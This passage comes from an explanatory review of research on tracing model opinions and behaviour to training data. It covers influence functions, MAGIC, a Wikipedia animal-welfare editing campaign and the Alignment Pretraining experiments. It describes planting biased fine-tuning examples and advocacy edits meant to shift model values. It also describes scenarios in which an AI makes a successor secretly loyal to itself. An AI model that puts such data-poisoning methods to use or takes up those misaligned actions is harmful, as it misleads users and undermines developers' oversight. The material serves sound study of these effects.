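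They also found that influence works differently for reasoning than for facts. For simple arithmetic and algebra questions, the answer almost never appeared in the top 500 documents, even when the sample contained it. Individual documents usually had less influence than they did on factual answers, and documents that influenced the answer to one question tended to influence answers to others of the same type. If a political opinion is more like a reasoning skill than a fact, its sources may be spread over so many texts that a list of the top ten explains very little.

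### Scores that change between training runs

Random variation between training runs affects influence scores as well as stance scores. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore try to predict how a dataset affects the whole distribution of outputs over many runs. A text can change that distribution without changing its average. Suppose every model trained without a certain essay has a stance score of 0.2, while half the models trained with it score 0.5 and the other half score −0.1. The average is still 0.2, so the essay's counterfactual influence, which is the difference between the two averages, is zero even though the essay changed every model's stance.

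Mlodozeniec and colleagues also partly defend influence functions. They derive the formula as a limit of unrolled differentiation, which follows a text's effect through the steps of training. This derivation doesn't assume a bowl-shaped loss, an assumption that neural networks violate. It gives the formula a better theoretical basis but doesn't remove the variation in the scores.

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, measured how much influence scores vary between training runs of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. When they swapped the positions of two images in the training order and left the rest unchanged, one image's score was high if it came early in training and much lower if it came later. Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK each selected different images as most influential from one run to the next.

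Their alternative collects two sets of numbers during a single training run. One set records how similar the query's gradient is to the gradients of random batches that include the text in question, and the other does the same for batches without it. The influence of the text is how easily one can tell the two sets apart. For any cut-off between them, let α be the share of the first set that falls on the wrong side and β the share of the second set that does. The score is

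μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. If both error rates are 50%, the sets are indistinguishable and μ is 0. If both are about 9%, μ is 2.64. The algorithm tries many cut-offs and keeps the μ with the largest magnitude, which probably exaggerates the influence of texts that have little.

### Planted opinions about Joe Biden

Panda and colleagues also tested this method on opinions, in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. They added 50 biased examples about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion to LIMA, a small set of example conversations, and used it to fine-tune an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. One example pairs a request for two of Biden's diplomatic initiatives with a response that lists them and adds that critics see them as "more about optics than effective change". On ten multiple-choice questions per topic, the model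 gave 40% more negative answers about Biden and 60% more about abortion than a model trained without the biased examples.

For Biden, the top fifth of the f-INE ranking contained more than 60% of the planted examples. The top fifth of the ranking by LESS, which averages gradient similarity over checkpoints, contained 44%, compared with 20% expected from a random ranking. Relative to their size, the f-INE scores varied 64% less than the LESS scores over three training runs. One planted text was a story about Biden's childhood with only hints of cynicism. f-INE gave it a score of 2.64 and ranked it in the top 10%, but LESS missed it because the text stood out at only a few checkpoints, which had little effect on the average.

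Even with a recall of 60%, a person would have to read many texts. LIMA has about 1,000 examples, so the top fifth holds more than 200 texts, and only about 30 of them would be the planted texts about Biden.

The test also can't show whether the scores detect a text's stance or only its topic. All 50 planted texts were about Biden, and a general set of example conversations probably contains few others about him, so a keyword search for his name might have done better than f-INE or LESS. The researchers compared f-INE only with LESS and a random ranking. A stricter test would plant both favourable and critical texts about Biden and check whether the scores distinguish them.

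### Methods that rank different documents

The variation in any one method would matter less if several methods chose the same documents, but one study found very little agreement between different families of methods. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings and shared words. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven models on five datasets each and had every method rank 1,000 random documents. Rankings from gradient methods had almost no correlation with those from text embeddings, and the pattern of low agreement between families was stable across models.

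Even the gradient methods ranked the full set of documents differently depending on whether they used the Hessian. But Schoenegger and Roth found that one gradient method's scores could usually predict which of two random documents another gradient method would rank higher. They conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of documents without agreeing on the full ranking.

That conclusion is doubtful, because the pairs came from the whole set. If two methods order three quarters of all pairs the same way, their rank correlation (Kendall's tau) is 0.5. But the researchers fitted a separate prediction for each query, so a method that reversed another's order would also count as predicting it well. The methods could therefore predict each other well and still have almost no average correlation, if they agree on some queries and reverse each other on others. In that case, using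 one as a substitute for another would be unreliable.

The implementation also affects the rankings. Sindlinger and colleagues computed K-FAC-type scores in several ways on 16 queries per construction. One way, which processes queries in batches as Grosse and colleagues did, gave rankings that correlated with the others at only 0.20 to 0.75, but its precision was at most six percentage points below the best. Two rankings can therefore be about equally accurate and still rank different documents highly, so a claim about one particular document is much less reliable than a claim about the kind of document that ranks highly.

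Schoenegger and Roth also read 60 sets of top-ranked documents. BM25 often matched repeated instructions and prompt templates. Methods based on gradients, internal states and embeddings sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date, though the two share no topic. If an assistant declines to take sides on immigration, these methods might therefore rank refusals on unrelated subjects highest.

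### Topic instead of trait

Most influence queries measure how training texts affect the probability of a particular answer, and that probability depends on much more than the trait being studied. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi, 2026) reports that such queries return examples tied to generic concepts in the question rather than to the trait.

Researchers can instead measure influence on a concept inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer represents it as a long list of numbers. A linear probe is a direction in the space of these numbers, found by comparing texts that have a trait with texts that lack it. Concept Influence replaces the gradient of the answer's log probability with the gradient of how far the numbers move along that direction. Researchers can also use features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks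 the numbers into components people can often interpret.

Kowal and colleagues tested the method on real post-training data and on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. The method performed about as well as ordinary influence functions, and simple approximations based on probes were more than ten times as fast.

For opinions, the method depends on how well the probe isolates the stance. Suppose researchers train a probe to detect support for immigration, using newspaper columns in favour and forum posts against. The probe could partly learn to tell newspapers from forums, and the top-ranked documents would then be newspaper articles on any subject. Training the probe on arguments for and against from the same publications would reduce this problem.

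### Contrasting "agree" with "disagree"

A simpler remedy is to measure influence on the stance score, meaning a text's influence on "agree" minus its influence on "disagree". Suppose that a model agrees with the statement "The government should admit more immigrants", and that four training texts have these influences on the log probability of each answer:

| Training text | Influence on "agree" | Influence on "disagree" | Difference |
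|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion survey on other subjects | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Page of visa statistics | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Essay for more immigration | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Essay against more immigration | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.15 |

Ranking documents by their influence on "agree" alone puts the survey first, because it shares the question's format, and the visa statistics second, because they share its topic. The supporting essay comes third, and even the opposing essay has a positive score. Ranking by the difference moves the supporting essay to the top.

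The grammar experiments suggest that comparing a document's influence on two opposing answers can help a lot. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by their influence on the correct test sentence, and also by the difference between their influence on the correct and incorrect ones. The choice mattered little for quantifiers, wh-islands and facts, but ranking by the difference gave much higher precision for reflexives and polarity items. A political question with "agree" and "disagree" as answers resembles the reflexive pairs, which also differ in a single word. The method can be used on political questions without knowing which answer is correct, as grammar requires, because it only needs two opposing answers.

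Scaling gradients to length 1 can distort the difference between a text's scores for two opposing answers. Suppose the gradient for "agree" is (3, 4) and the gradient for "disagree" is (3, 0), where the first number reflects the topic and the second the stance. A text with gradient (1, 0) is purely about the topic, so it should favor neither answer. It scores 3 on both, a difference of 0. But if we first scale the answers' gradients, they become (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). The text then scores 0.6 and 1, a difference of −0.4, so it wrongly appears to push the model towards "disagree". Subtracting the two gradients before scaling avoids this error.

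The contrast may also favour texts merely because they contain the word "agree", just as K-FAC's hits for reflexives nearly always repeated the pronoun in the query. As with any stance score, averaging over the original statement and its negation cancels this effect.

The controlled pretraining test would be hard to repeat with a real political opinion, because it requires a property that a filter can separate from the rest of the corpus and that the model learns from specific examples. Stance classifiers make too many errors to separate opinions this way, and a model might form an opinion from texts that never state it. Researchers could avoid the classification problem by inventing a policy, as Chang and colleagues invented facts, and adding essays for and against it to the corpus. They would then know every text on the subject and which side it takes, and could check whether influence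 scores rank the supporting essays above the opposing ones.

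## A view on animal welfare traced to individual Wikipedia edits

Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) report in *Small edits, large models* that a small group of volunteers editing Wikipedia can shape how a language model handles animal welfare. Their main evidence comes from MAGIC, a method that follows each document's effect through every step of a training run, whereas influence functions start from the finished model.

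### Following a document through every training step

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives each training document a weight that multiplies its loss during training. A weight of 1 means ordinary training, and a weight of 0 removes the document. The weights determine the model's final parameters, which determine its behavior. A document's score is the rate at which the behavior changes with that document's weight, when all weights are 1.

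The calculation runs backwards from the end of training:

1. Compute the gradient of the behavior with respect to the final parameters.
2. Load the parameters and the batch from the last step. For each document in the batch, compute how a change in its weight would have changed the result of that step, and multiply this by the gradient.
3. Compute how the behavior would have changed if the parameters before that step had been slightly different. This is the gradient for the step before.
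4. Repeat until the first step, then add up each document's contributions.

Suppose a model has one parameter, which is also its stance score and starts at 0. The first training step uses an essay that pulls the parameter towards 1, and the second uses a neutral text that pulls it towards 0. Each step moves the parameter half the distance to its target, so the stance score goes to 0.5 and then to 0.25. The neutral text changed the parameter by −0.25, so the text's score is −0.25. The essay changed it by 0.5, but the second step halves any earlier change, so the essay's score is 0.25. Retraining without the essay would leave the parameter at 0, which is 0.25 lower and matches the essay's score. TracIn, which doesn't account for the later step, would give the essay 0.5.

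To predict the effect of removing several documents, MAGIC adds up their scores. In the example, the two scores add up to zero, so MAGIC predicts that removing both texts would change nothing. In fact the stance score would fall from 0.25 to 0. The predictions get worse as more data is removed, because the scores are rates of change measured with all the documents present.

### A run that researchers can repeat exactly

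The backward calculation needs the parameters from before every training step, and storing them all would take far too much space. MAGIC uses REPLAY, an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) that saves a few checkpoints and rebuilds the other parameters by rerunning parts of the training. The rebuilt steps must match the originals, so Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting parameters and the order of the documents.

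The score estimates how one particular model would have differed without a document, whereas counterfactual influence is an average over many training runs. Researchers can estimate that average by repeating the procedure with different data orders and starting weights.

The training must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the gradient. Many standard training recipes aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom add a small constant to one of the optimiser's formulas to prevent sudden jumps. Another solution is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but the documents used in those steps then get no score.

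### Accuracy and cost

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing a random 1% of the training data, retraining the model and comparing its loss on a test example with the loss MAGIC predicted. They did this for many random subsets. For a two-billion-parameter Gemma model that they fine-tuned on instructions, the predicted and actual losses had an average rank correlation of 0.97, while older methods did no better than guessing.

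*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which describes the software library that the Wikipedia study used, repeated the test on GPT-2 with 400 retrained models. MAGIC's correlation was 0.98, compared with 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. The test suits MAGIC because MAGIC follows the particular training run being repeated, while the other two methods use only the finished model.

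Accuracy can fall quickly as researchers remove more data. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, found that MAGIC's correlation for an image classifier dropped from 0.91 with 1% of the data removed to 0.78 with 5% removed. It stayed above 0.99 at both levels for a small language model fine-tuned on 2,048 examples.

The main drawback is cost. Each query needs its own backward pass, which Ilyas and Engstrom say costs three to five times as much as training the model. For the larger Olmo 3 Think model, which cost about $2.75 million to train, each query would cost $8 million to $14 million. Chen and colleagues combined queries so that they could estimate the scores for 500 of them from 50 backward passes, but for the small language model, the scores' correlation with retraining fell from 0.995 to 0.39.

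MAGIC also needs checkpoints from the training run, so Quirke and colleagues note that researchers working with open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen can use it only on fine-tuning they do themselves. In their largest example, Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens and traced its knowledge of biosecurity. Removing the most influential 10% of tokens and retraining raised the loss on biosecurity questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) studied the much larger Dolma 3 corpus by grouping the documents into bins and using TrackStar instead of MAGIC.

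### The edits and the queries

The volunteers, who call themselves the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, add sourced material on animal welfare to articles about subjects such as fast-food chains, animal sentience and politicians. Brazilek and colleagues had records of 125 edits to 115 pages. These included the pages on McDonald's and the African Development Bank, according to *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia*, a summary of the study on the forum LessWrong.

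Seven of the 125 records contained no text, which left 118 edits. The researchers added 118 random extracts from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as controls. They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, a model with one billion parameters, on all 236 documents. They used each document once, in batches of four, so the run took about 59 steps.

The researchers used 80 queries about animal welfare, such as "What is Supermarket D's animal welfare policy?" (the paper replaces the names), and 90 general queries about the same companies and people, such as "How many stores does Supermarket D have?" They used MAGIC to estimate how much removing each document would raise the model's loss on each set of queries. They repeated this for five random orders of the documents, making ten runs in all.

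### The top ten documents

On the animal welfare queries, the ten most influential documents were all edits by the volunteers in each of the five orders. A random ranking would produce this about once in 1,250 tries. On the general queries, four to six of the top ten were edits, close to the five expected by chance. This rules out the explanation that the edits were just better training text than the controls, since better text should have ranked higher on both sets of queries.

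A typical edit had a small effect. On the welfare queries, the average edit lowered the loss by about 0.003 more than the average control did. If the loss is averaged over tokens, as is usual, that makes each token of a query about 0.3% more likely. On the general queries, the difference was 6 to 30 times smaller, but it was statistically significant in four of the five orders. The paper's statement that the edits had "no effect on unrelated queries" is therefore slightly too strong.

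Brazilek and colleagues also checked MAGIC's predictions against retraining, using five subsets of documents in each of ten runs. The predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation of 1.00 in every run. The researchers report a p-value below 10⁻²³, which is impossible for any one run. Five subsets can be ordered in only 120 ways, so a perfect match has a 1 in 120 probability of occurring by chance. Still, ten perfect matches are good evidence that MAGIC worked on this small dataset, and they are consistent with the results on GPT-2.

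The choice of controls is a bigger problem. The control extracts were about random subjects, so the test compares text about animal welfare with text about other things. It can't show whether the volunteers' edits had more influence than other writing on animal welfare would have had. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using welfare text by other writers in future work. They avoided the earlier versions of the edited pages because these share names and some subject matter with the edits, which would have weakened the contrast. But a model would have trained on the earlier version of a page if the volunteers had not edited it, so comparing the two versions would come closer to measuring what the campaign changed.

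### Which edits ranked highest

The order of the top documents varied between runs, so Brazilek and colleagues discuss only edits that reached the top ten in at least three of the five orders. One section, on a restaurant group's promise to phase out eggs from caged hens and a campaign group's complaint about its slow progress, did so in four. Four others did so in three:

- a politician's record on a state ballot measure about confining farm animals and on a federal farm bill
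- a national committee's review of pig farming
- activists' criticism of a development bank for financing intensive animal agriculture
- a supermarket's commitment to sell only cage-free eggs by 2027

The researchers observe that these edits give specific commitments, organisations and dates. Scorecard ratings and short statements of a politician's position did not consistently rank near the top. The researchers noticed this pattern in the rankings but didn't rewrite any edits to test it. The detailed edits may have ranked high because they share more words with the queries, such as "Supermarket E cage free eggs". In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) test the effect of wording by fine-tuning models on texts that differ in features such as certainty and emotion.

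### TrackStar and fine-tuning

In a second test, Brazilek and colleagues used TrackStar on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with better controls than before. They took 36 sections on animal welfare from 31 of the edited pages and paired each with another section of the same article, such as one on the company's history.

| Share of welfare sections among the | Welfare queries | General queries |
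|---|---|---|
| top 5 | 68.0% | 51.7% |
| top 10 | 66.6% | 49.4% |
| top 15 | 63.7% | 48.3% |

The pairing rules out company names and article popularity as explanations for the result. But a section on a supermarket's treatment of hens is closer in topic to a question about animal welfare than a section on the supermarket's history, so a keyword search might have given the same result. The researchers don't report a BM25 baseline. TrackStar would also score these sections even if Llama hadn't trained on them, so the test shows that the model's gradients link the sections to the queries, but not that the sections influenced the released model.

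In a third test, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the smaller model on the 118 edits and another on the 118 controls. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

| Model | Perplexity on welfare text | Perplexity on control text |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Fine-tuned on the controls | 12.4 | 11.4 |

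Training on the edits lowered perplexity on welfare text by 29%, and training on the controls lowered perplexity on control text by 26%. The controls share no topic, so the 26% improvement can't come from learning about a subject. The model may have memorised parts of the controls or learned their formatting, and it may have done the same with the edits. Brazilek and colleagues call the welfare text "held-out" in the abstract but don't describe setting any text aside for testing.

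### Predicted text and opinions

None of these tests measured a stance. The published example queries are questions and search phrases without answers, so a document apparently scored well with MAGIC if it made the words of the question easier to predict. An egg industry press release defending cages would contain many of the same words and might have ranked just as high. Brazilek and colleagues refer to "LLM values" in their title, but they say that they measured prediction quality and "not what a chatbot actually says in conversation".

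MAGIC could trace a stance, because it works with any number that changes smoothly with the model's parameters. Researchers could replace the loss with a stance score for a statement such as "Farmers should be allowed to keep hens in cages". The Bergson library can also handle written replies. The model writes several replies to a prompt, another model scores how strongly each one shows a given behavior, and the library uses these scores to weight the replies' gradients. In *Compassion in Machine Learning*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh present a benchmark of reasoning about animal welfare that would be a suitable test, but the Wikipedia study reports no results on it.

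### From 236 documents to trillions of tokens

Brazilek and colleagues conclude that the edits have "already shaped" how the largest commercial models handle animal welfare. They accept that a document's influence shrinks as the training data grows, but estimate that it would be only two to five times weaker in those models than in their experiment. Part of the estimate is a calculation for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, with Wikipedia given triple weight and repeated three times. They compare this with the roughly one trillion tokens that they assume for the pretraining of their small Llama model:

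15 trillion / (3 × 3 × 1 trillion) = 1.7

The comparison uses the wrong dataset. The experiment measured influence during fine-tuning on 236 documents, half of which were the edits. If those documents averaged 500 tokens, the fine-tuning set had 118,000 tokens, and the same formula gives a dilution of about 14 million instead of 1.7. The larger figure isn't a reliable forecast either, because fine-tuning and pretraining use different step sizes and influence may not shrink in exact proportion to the data. But an experiment in which the edits are half of the training documents provides very little evidence about their effect in a corpus such as Olmo 3's training mix, where Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04%.

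The researchers also argue that news reports, press releases and campaign groups reinforce the edits by repeating the same facts. This repetition may well strengthen a model's association between a company and animal welfare. But it also lowers the edits' counterfactual influence, as with the rent-cap post, because a model trained without the edits could learn the association from the other sources.

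The paper doesn't give the dates of the edits, so it's unclear whether the volunteers made them early enough for a particular commercial model to have trained on them. GPT-4, one of the models the paper names, came out in March 2023.

### The researchers' stake in the result

The researchers have an interest in finding that the edits work. Gnauck belongs to the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, the group whose edits the study evaluates. Brazilek works at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML). Its mission, according to its *Who We Are* page, is to ensure that AI systems "reflect compassion for all sentient beings". The researchers disclose in the paper that they are affiliated with animal welfare research organisations. They also recommend Wikipedia editing to advocacy groups as a cheap way to influence AI, and suggest scaling up to several hundred edits.

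Other researchers can check the rankings, because the fine-tuned models are public and the data is available on request, so these interests don't undermine the rankings. But they are a reason to be more careful with the claims about opinions and commercial models, which go well beyond the measurements in the direction that would help the campaign.

Readers of the LessWrong summary also objected that using Wikipedia for advocacy conflicts with its aim of neutrality. One pointed to Wikipedia's ban on recruiting editors to influence decisions. Others replied that the ban concerns disputes between editors, and that the volunteers cite reliable sources and follow Wikipedia's rules.

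## Retraining with documents added or removed

Influence functions and MAGIC only predict how a model's stance would differ if it had trained on different data. Retraining the model is a stronger test because it needs no approximation, and a document can't appear influential merely because it resembles the question. But changing a training set nearly always changes more than the one thing researchers want to test, so they have to choose the comparison carefully.

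### Three ways to change the data

Training a model from scratch without a set of documents comes closest to the definition. This requires a full training run and a filter that catches nearly all the relevant text. If the retrained model still takes the same stance, either the documents didn't matter or the filter missed enough similar text to produce it.

Continuing to train a finished model on added documents takes far less compute than retraining it from scratch. Researchers have done this with partisan forums, Chinese state news and, in the Wikipedia study, edits about animal welfare. A change in the model's score shows that the text can change its stance, but not that the text did so during the original training, when it was a tiny part of the corpus.

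Researchers can also start from a checkpoint partway through training and finish with some documents added or left out. This mixes the added documents with ordinary text and lets several versions of the model share the expensive early part of training. But leaving documents out after the checkpoint doesn't undo what the model already learned from them, so the result may understate how much a stance depended on them.

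These experiments each need a matched control corpus. Suppose researchers continue training a model on 1,000 magazine essays in favour of rent caps, and its stance score rises from 0.20 to 0.50. They train another copy of the original model on 1,000 essays against rent caps from the same magazines, and its score rises to 0.40. Most of the rise must come from something the two sets share, such as their subject or style, or from the extra training itself. The side the essays take accounts for a difference of only 0.10.

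Experiments that remove documents also need a control. Researchers have to replace the removed documents with other text so that the filtered model trains on the same amount. If they replace essays on rent caps with recipes, they change the topic of the training text as well as its politics.

### Six partisan corpora

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued training two models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six corpora of about the same size. Three came from news outlets (left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning) and three from Reddit forums (left-leaning, non-political and right-leaning). The researchers then placed each model on the Political Compass, whose axes run from −10 to +10. RoBERTa, which predicts missing words, filled the gap in "I … with this statement". GPT-2 wrote replies, and another model judged whether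 they agreed with the statement.

Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left or towards social liberalism, and right-leaning text moved them the other way. In the most striking case, training on left-leaning Reddit forums moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the authoritarian side, to −3.03. Most of the other shifts were small.

Feng and colleagues report that RoBERTa's score on the social axis changed by an average of 1.60 for Reddit and 0.64 for news. On the economic axis, the averages were 0.61 and 0.90. The 1.60 can't be the average size of the shifts, because the left-leaning Reddit corpus alone moved the social score by 6.00, so the average over the three Reddit corpora would be at least 2.00. The researchers may have let shifts in opposite directions cancel.

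Feng and colleagues split the corpora at 20 January 2017, the day Donald Trump took office, and trained separate models on the earlier and later text. Most models ended up further from the centre with the later text. But later text from right-leaning Reddit forums unexpectedly left RoBERTa further to the left on economics than earlier text from the same forums did, and GPT-2 showed a similar pattern with right-leaning news. The researchers speculate that the models had picked up anti-establishment views about the economy. When they trained RoBERTa on more text and with more passes over it, its economic score stayed near the centre, and its social score changed without approaching either end of the scale.

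Answering habits alone can move a Political Compass score by several points, so a change in RoBERTa's habits could explain part of even a six-point shift.

In a second test, which didn't use the questionnaire, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the RoBERTa models to detect hate speech. The models trained on left-leaning text scored one to two points higher on hate speech against Black people than those trained on right-leaning text. The right-leaning models scored 0.1 to 1.7 points higher on hate speech against white people. The paper describes the same pattern for hate speech against men, but the model trained on right-leaning Reddit forums scored lowest of the four models there. The partisan text evidently changed more than questionnaire answers, though the differences are small and uneven.

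### Ten ways to write about animals

Partisan corpora differ in many ways besides their politics. To isolate single features of a text, Brazilek and Dunn used 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals, with 100 pairs for each of ten linguistic features. In one pair, a crew member finds an animal in a ventilation shaft, which is "trembling, frightened" in one passage and "motionless" in the other. For each feature, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on the 100 passages with the feature and another on the 100 counterparts without it. Repeating this with five random seeds on two base models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, produced 200 fine-tuned models.

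The test had 50 questions, each with two prewritten answers. One answer favoured the animals, and the other used mostly the same vocabulary and acknowledged their welfare but reached a different conclusion. The score is the first answer's average log probability per token minus the second's. The table shows how much higher the score was with each feature than without it. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant.

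| Feature of the added text | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certain instead of tentative claims | +0.192 | +0.013* |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043* |
| Evaluations such as "admirable" | +0.164 | +0.039* |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe instead of mild harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Present instead of distant past | +0.069 | +0.069 |
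| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedged language | −0.142 | −0.095 |

The tenth feature, writing in the first person, had no significant effect on either model. An effect of 0.192 makes each token of the pro-animal answer about 21% more probable relative to the other answer. With ten tests per model, a stricter threshold of p < 0.005 would be reasonable. All nine Llama effects in the table meet it, but for Mistral only severe harm and sensory detail clearly do.

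Before any fine-tuning, both models preferred the pro-animal answer on 48 of the 50 questions, and Llama's score was 0.774. Fine-tuning on passages with emotion words lowered Llama's score to 0.656, and fine-tuning on the matched passages without them lowered it to 0.485. Emotional writing about animals therefore weakened Llama's stance relative to the original model but strengthened it relative to the matched passages. The control matters because only the comparison with the matched passages isolates the emotion words. The comparison with the original model also includes whatever else fine-tuning on 100 short passages does to a model.

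Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model learns a position only from text that asserts it, and that text describing a scene teaches the model just the scene. Their examples only partly fit this conclusion. The "certain" passage about the ventilation shaft reports that sensors have confirmed an animal's presence, which isn't a position on animal welfare. The narrative passage describes a scene, yet narrative raised the score. Brazilek and Dunn also acknowledge that the pro-animal answers in their test are slightly more declarative and that the other answers make more concessions. Training on assertive sentences might therefore favour the pro-animal answers through style alone. Fine-tuning on equally assertive passages about plumbing would show how much of the effect remains when the subject changes.

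They had first looked for these effects with MAGIC, but the largest ones changed sign between versions of the dataset. They also tried perplexity, the measure used in the Wikipedia study's fine-tuning test. Perplexity seemed to show effects of moral vocabulary and hedging, but these almost vanished once the paired passages shared the same welfare vocabulary.

### Removing a subject from pretraining

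In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data without biology text that could help someone build a weapon. They measured the models' knowledge, not their opinions, but few studies have removed documents and retrained at this scale.

Their strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which came to 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the final stage. A weaker version ran the flagged documents in the final stage through a classifier and dropped only 4.96%. It replaced them with flagged documents that had passed the classifier, to keep the amount of scientific text similar. All models trained on 550 billion tokens.

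The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on questions about the removed subject when they had to rate each possible answer separately. Their general knowledge didn't noticeably suffer. Further training on about 300 million tokens of related text restored little of the missing knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that removing documents works less well for tendencies than for facts, because a precise fact comes from a small set of documents, while a model can be rude or compliant without any precise knowledge. They cite two other studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate, even after safety training. They present this distinction as speculation, but it is a reason to doubt that a filter could remove a political opinion as cleanly as it removes knowledge of virology.

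The researchers also added documents containing false claims about biology, which often raised the filtered models' scores on the real questions. They suspect that the false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the questions. An added document can therefore change a model's score because of its subject, regardless of what it claims.

### Adding and removing text about AI

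Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used the same approach to test whether text about badly behaved AI systems makes a model more likely to choose bad behavior itself. Their test has 4,174 questions, each with an aligned action, which respects the intentions of the people in charge, and a misaligned one. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the first AI's own. They measured the share of questions on which the model picked the misaligned action.

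The models again had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For one model, the researchers removed text about AI, including stories about evil machines. The removed text made up 9.3% of the pretraining data. For others, they kept the ordinary text and added documents that language models had written about the situations in 2,671 of the questions. In one set of documents the AI acts well, and in the other it acts badly. Each set had about 2,800 documents per question and made up about 1% of the training text. All models then went through the same post-training, based on Olmo 3's Dolci data but without reinforcement learning.

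The table gives misalignment rates on the 2,671 questions. The base models' prompts described them as AIs, so the fairest comparison is with post-trained models given the instruction "You are an AI assistant".

| Change to the training text | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Aligned documents added throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
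| Aligned documents added in midtraining only | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| Aligned documents added in a final extra stage | 0.9% | 14.4% |
| Misaligned documents added throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Misaligned documents added in midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Misaligned documents added in a final extra stage | 73.5% | 47.5% |

Adding aligned documents throughout lowered the rate by 35.5 points in the base model and by 28.6 points after post-training, so about 80% of the effect remained. About 70% of the effect of removing text about AI remained. When the prompt omits the sentence about being an AI assistant, these shares fall to about 60% and 30%.

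The misaligned documents added throughout had the opposite effect after post-training, and the model was less misaligned than the one trained with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behavior may be easier to train out of a model that saw a lot of it early on. The result may be partly due to chance, because they could afford only one run per condition, at about $35,000 each, and their error bars measure variation between prompts rather than between runs.

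Comparing the aligned documents with the misaligned ones gives the best control, because both sets cover the same situations in nearly equal numbers. When added throughout training, the two sets produced rates 42 points apart in the base models and 14 points apart after post-training. Comparing either set with ordinary text is less well controlled, because adding the documents also had an effect unrelated to how the AI in them behaves. It lowered the post-trained models' accuracy on a test of physical reasoning from 66% to 55% with aligned documents and 54% with misaligned ones.

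The model with ordinary text was also the most sensitive to the order of the two options. A model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50% once the researchers averaged over both orders, so this sensitivity pulls the model's rate up towards 50%. It probably explains only part of the gap between 31% and 45%. For most prompts, the models chose the first option 40–60% of the time, and a bias at the edge of that range would raise a rate of 31% to only about 35%.

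The researchers wrote no documents about 1,503 held-back questions based on textbooks. On those questions, aligned documents still lowered the base model's rate from 40% to 6%, but misaligned documents added throughout training had no effect. In a separate experiment, fiction with kind and reliable AI characters was much less effective than documents about the specific situations. The filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, favourable or not, so the lower rate after filtering can't be attributed to the removal of hostile portrayals alone.

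### Why late text may count for more

In the base models, documents had a larger effect when the researchers added them only late in training. One possible reason is that the effect had less training in which to fade, as the effect of the invented facts did in the OLMo experiment. Another possible reason is that the step size in Tice and colleagues' training runs fell to 0.000012 by the end of pretraining and then rose to 0.000225 for midtraining. A document at the start of midtraining could therefore change the parameters nearly 19 times as much as one with the same gradient at the end of pretraining.

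In the final extra stage, the added documents made up half of the one billion tokens, compared with about 1% of the text in the other conditions. The high rate of 73.5% may therefore reflect the documents' concentration as much as their timing.

Midtraining allows a better comparison. A model that received misaligned documents only during midtraining ended up at 67%. Another model received the same midtraining documents, plus five billion tokens of misaligned documents earlier, yet ended up at 51%. Its rate dropped sharply early in midtraining, while it was still training on misaligned documents. Tice and colleagues found no error in their setup that would obviously explain this.

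The advantage of late text may also disappear after post-training. In post-trained models, aligned documents worked best when they had been present throughout pretraining. An experiment that adds text to a finished base model can therefore give a poor estimate of that text's effect in ordinary pretraining.

### Models that stop at a certain year

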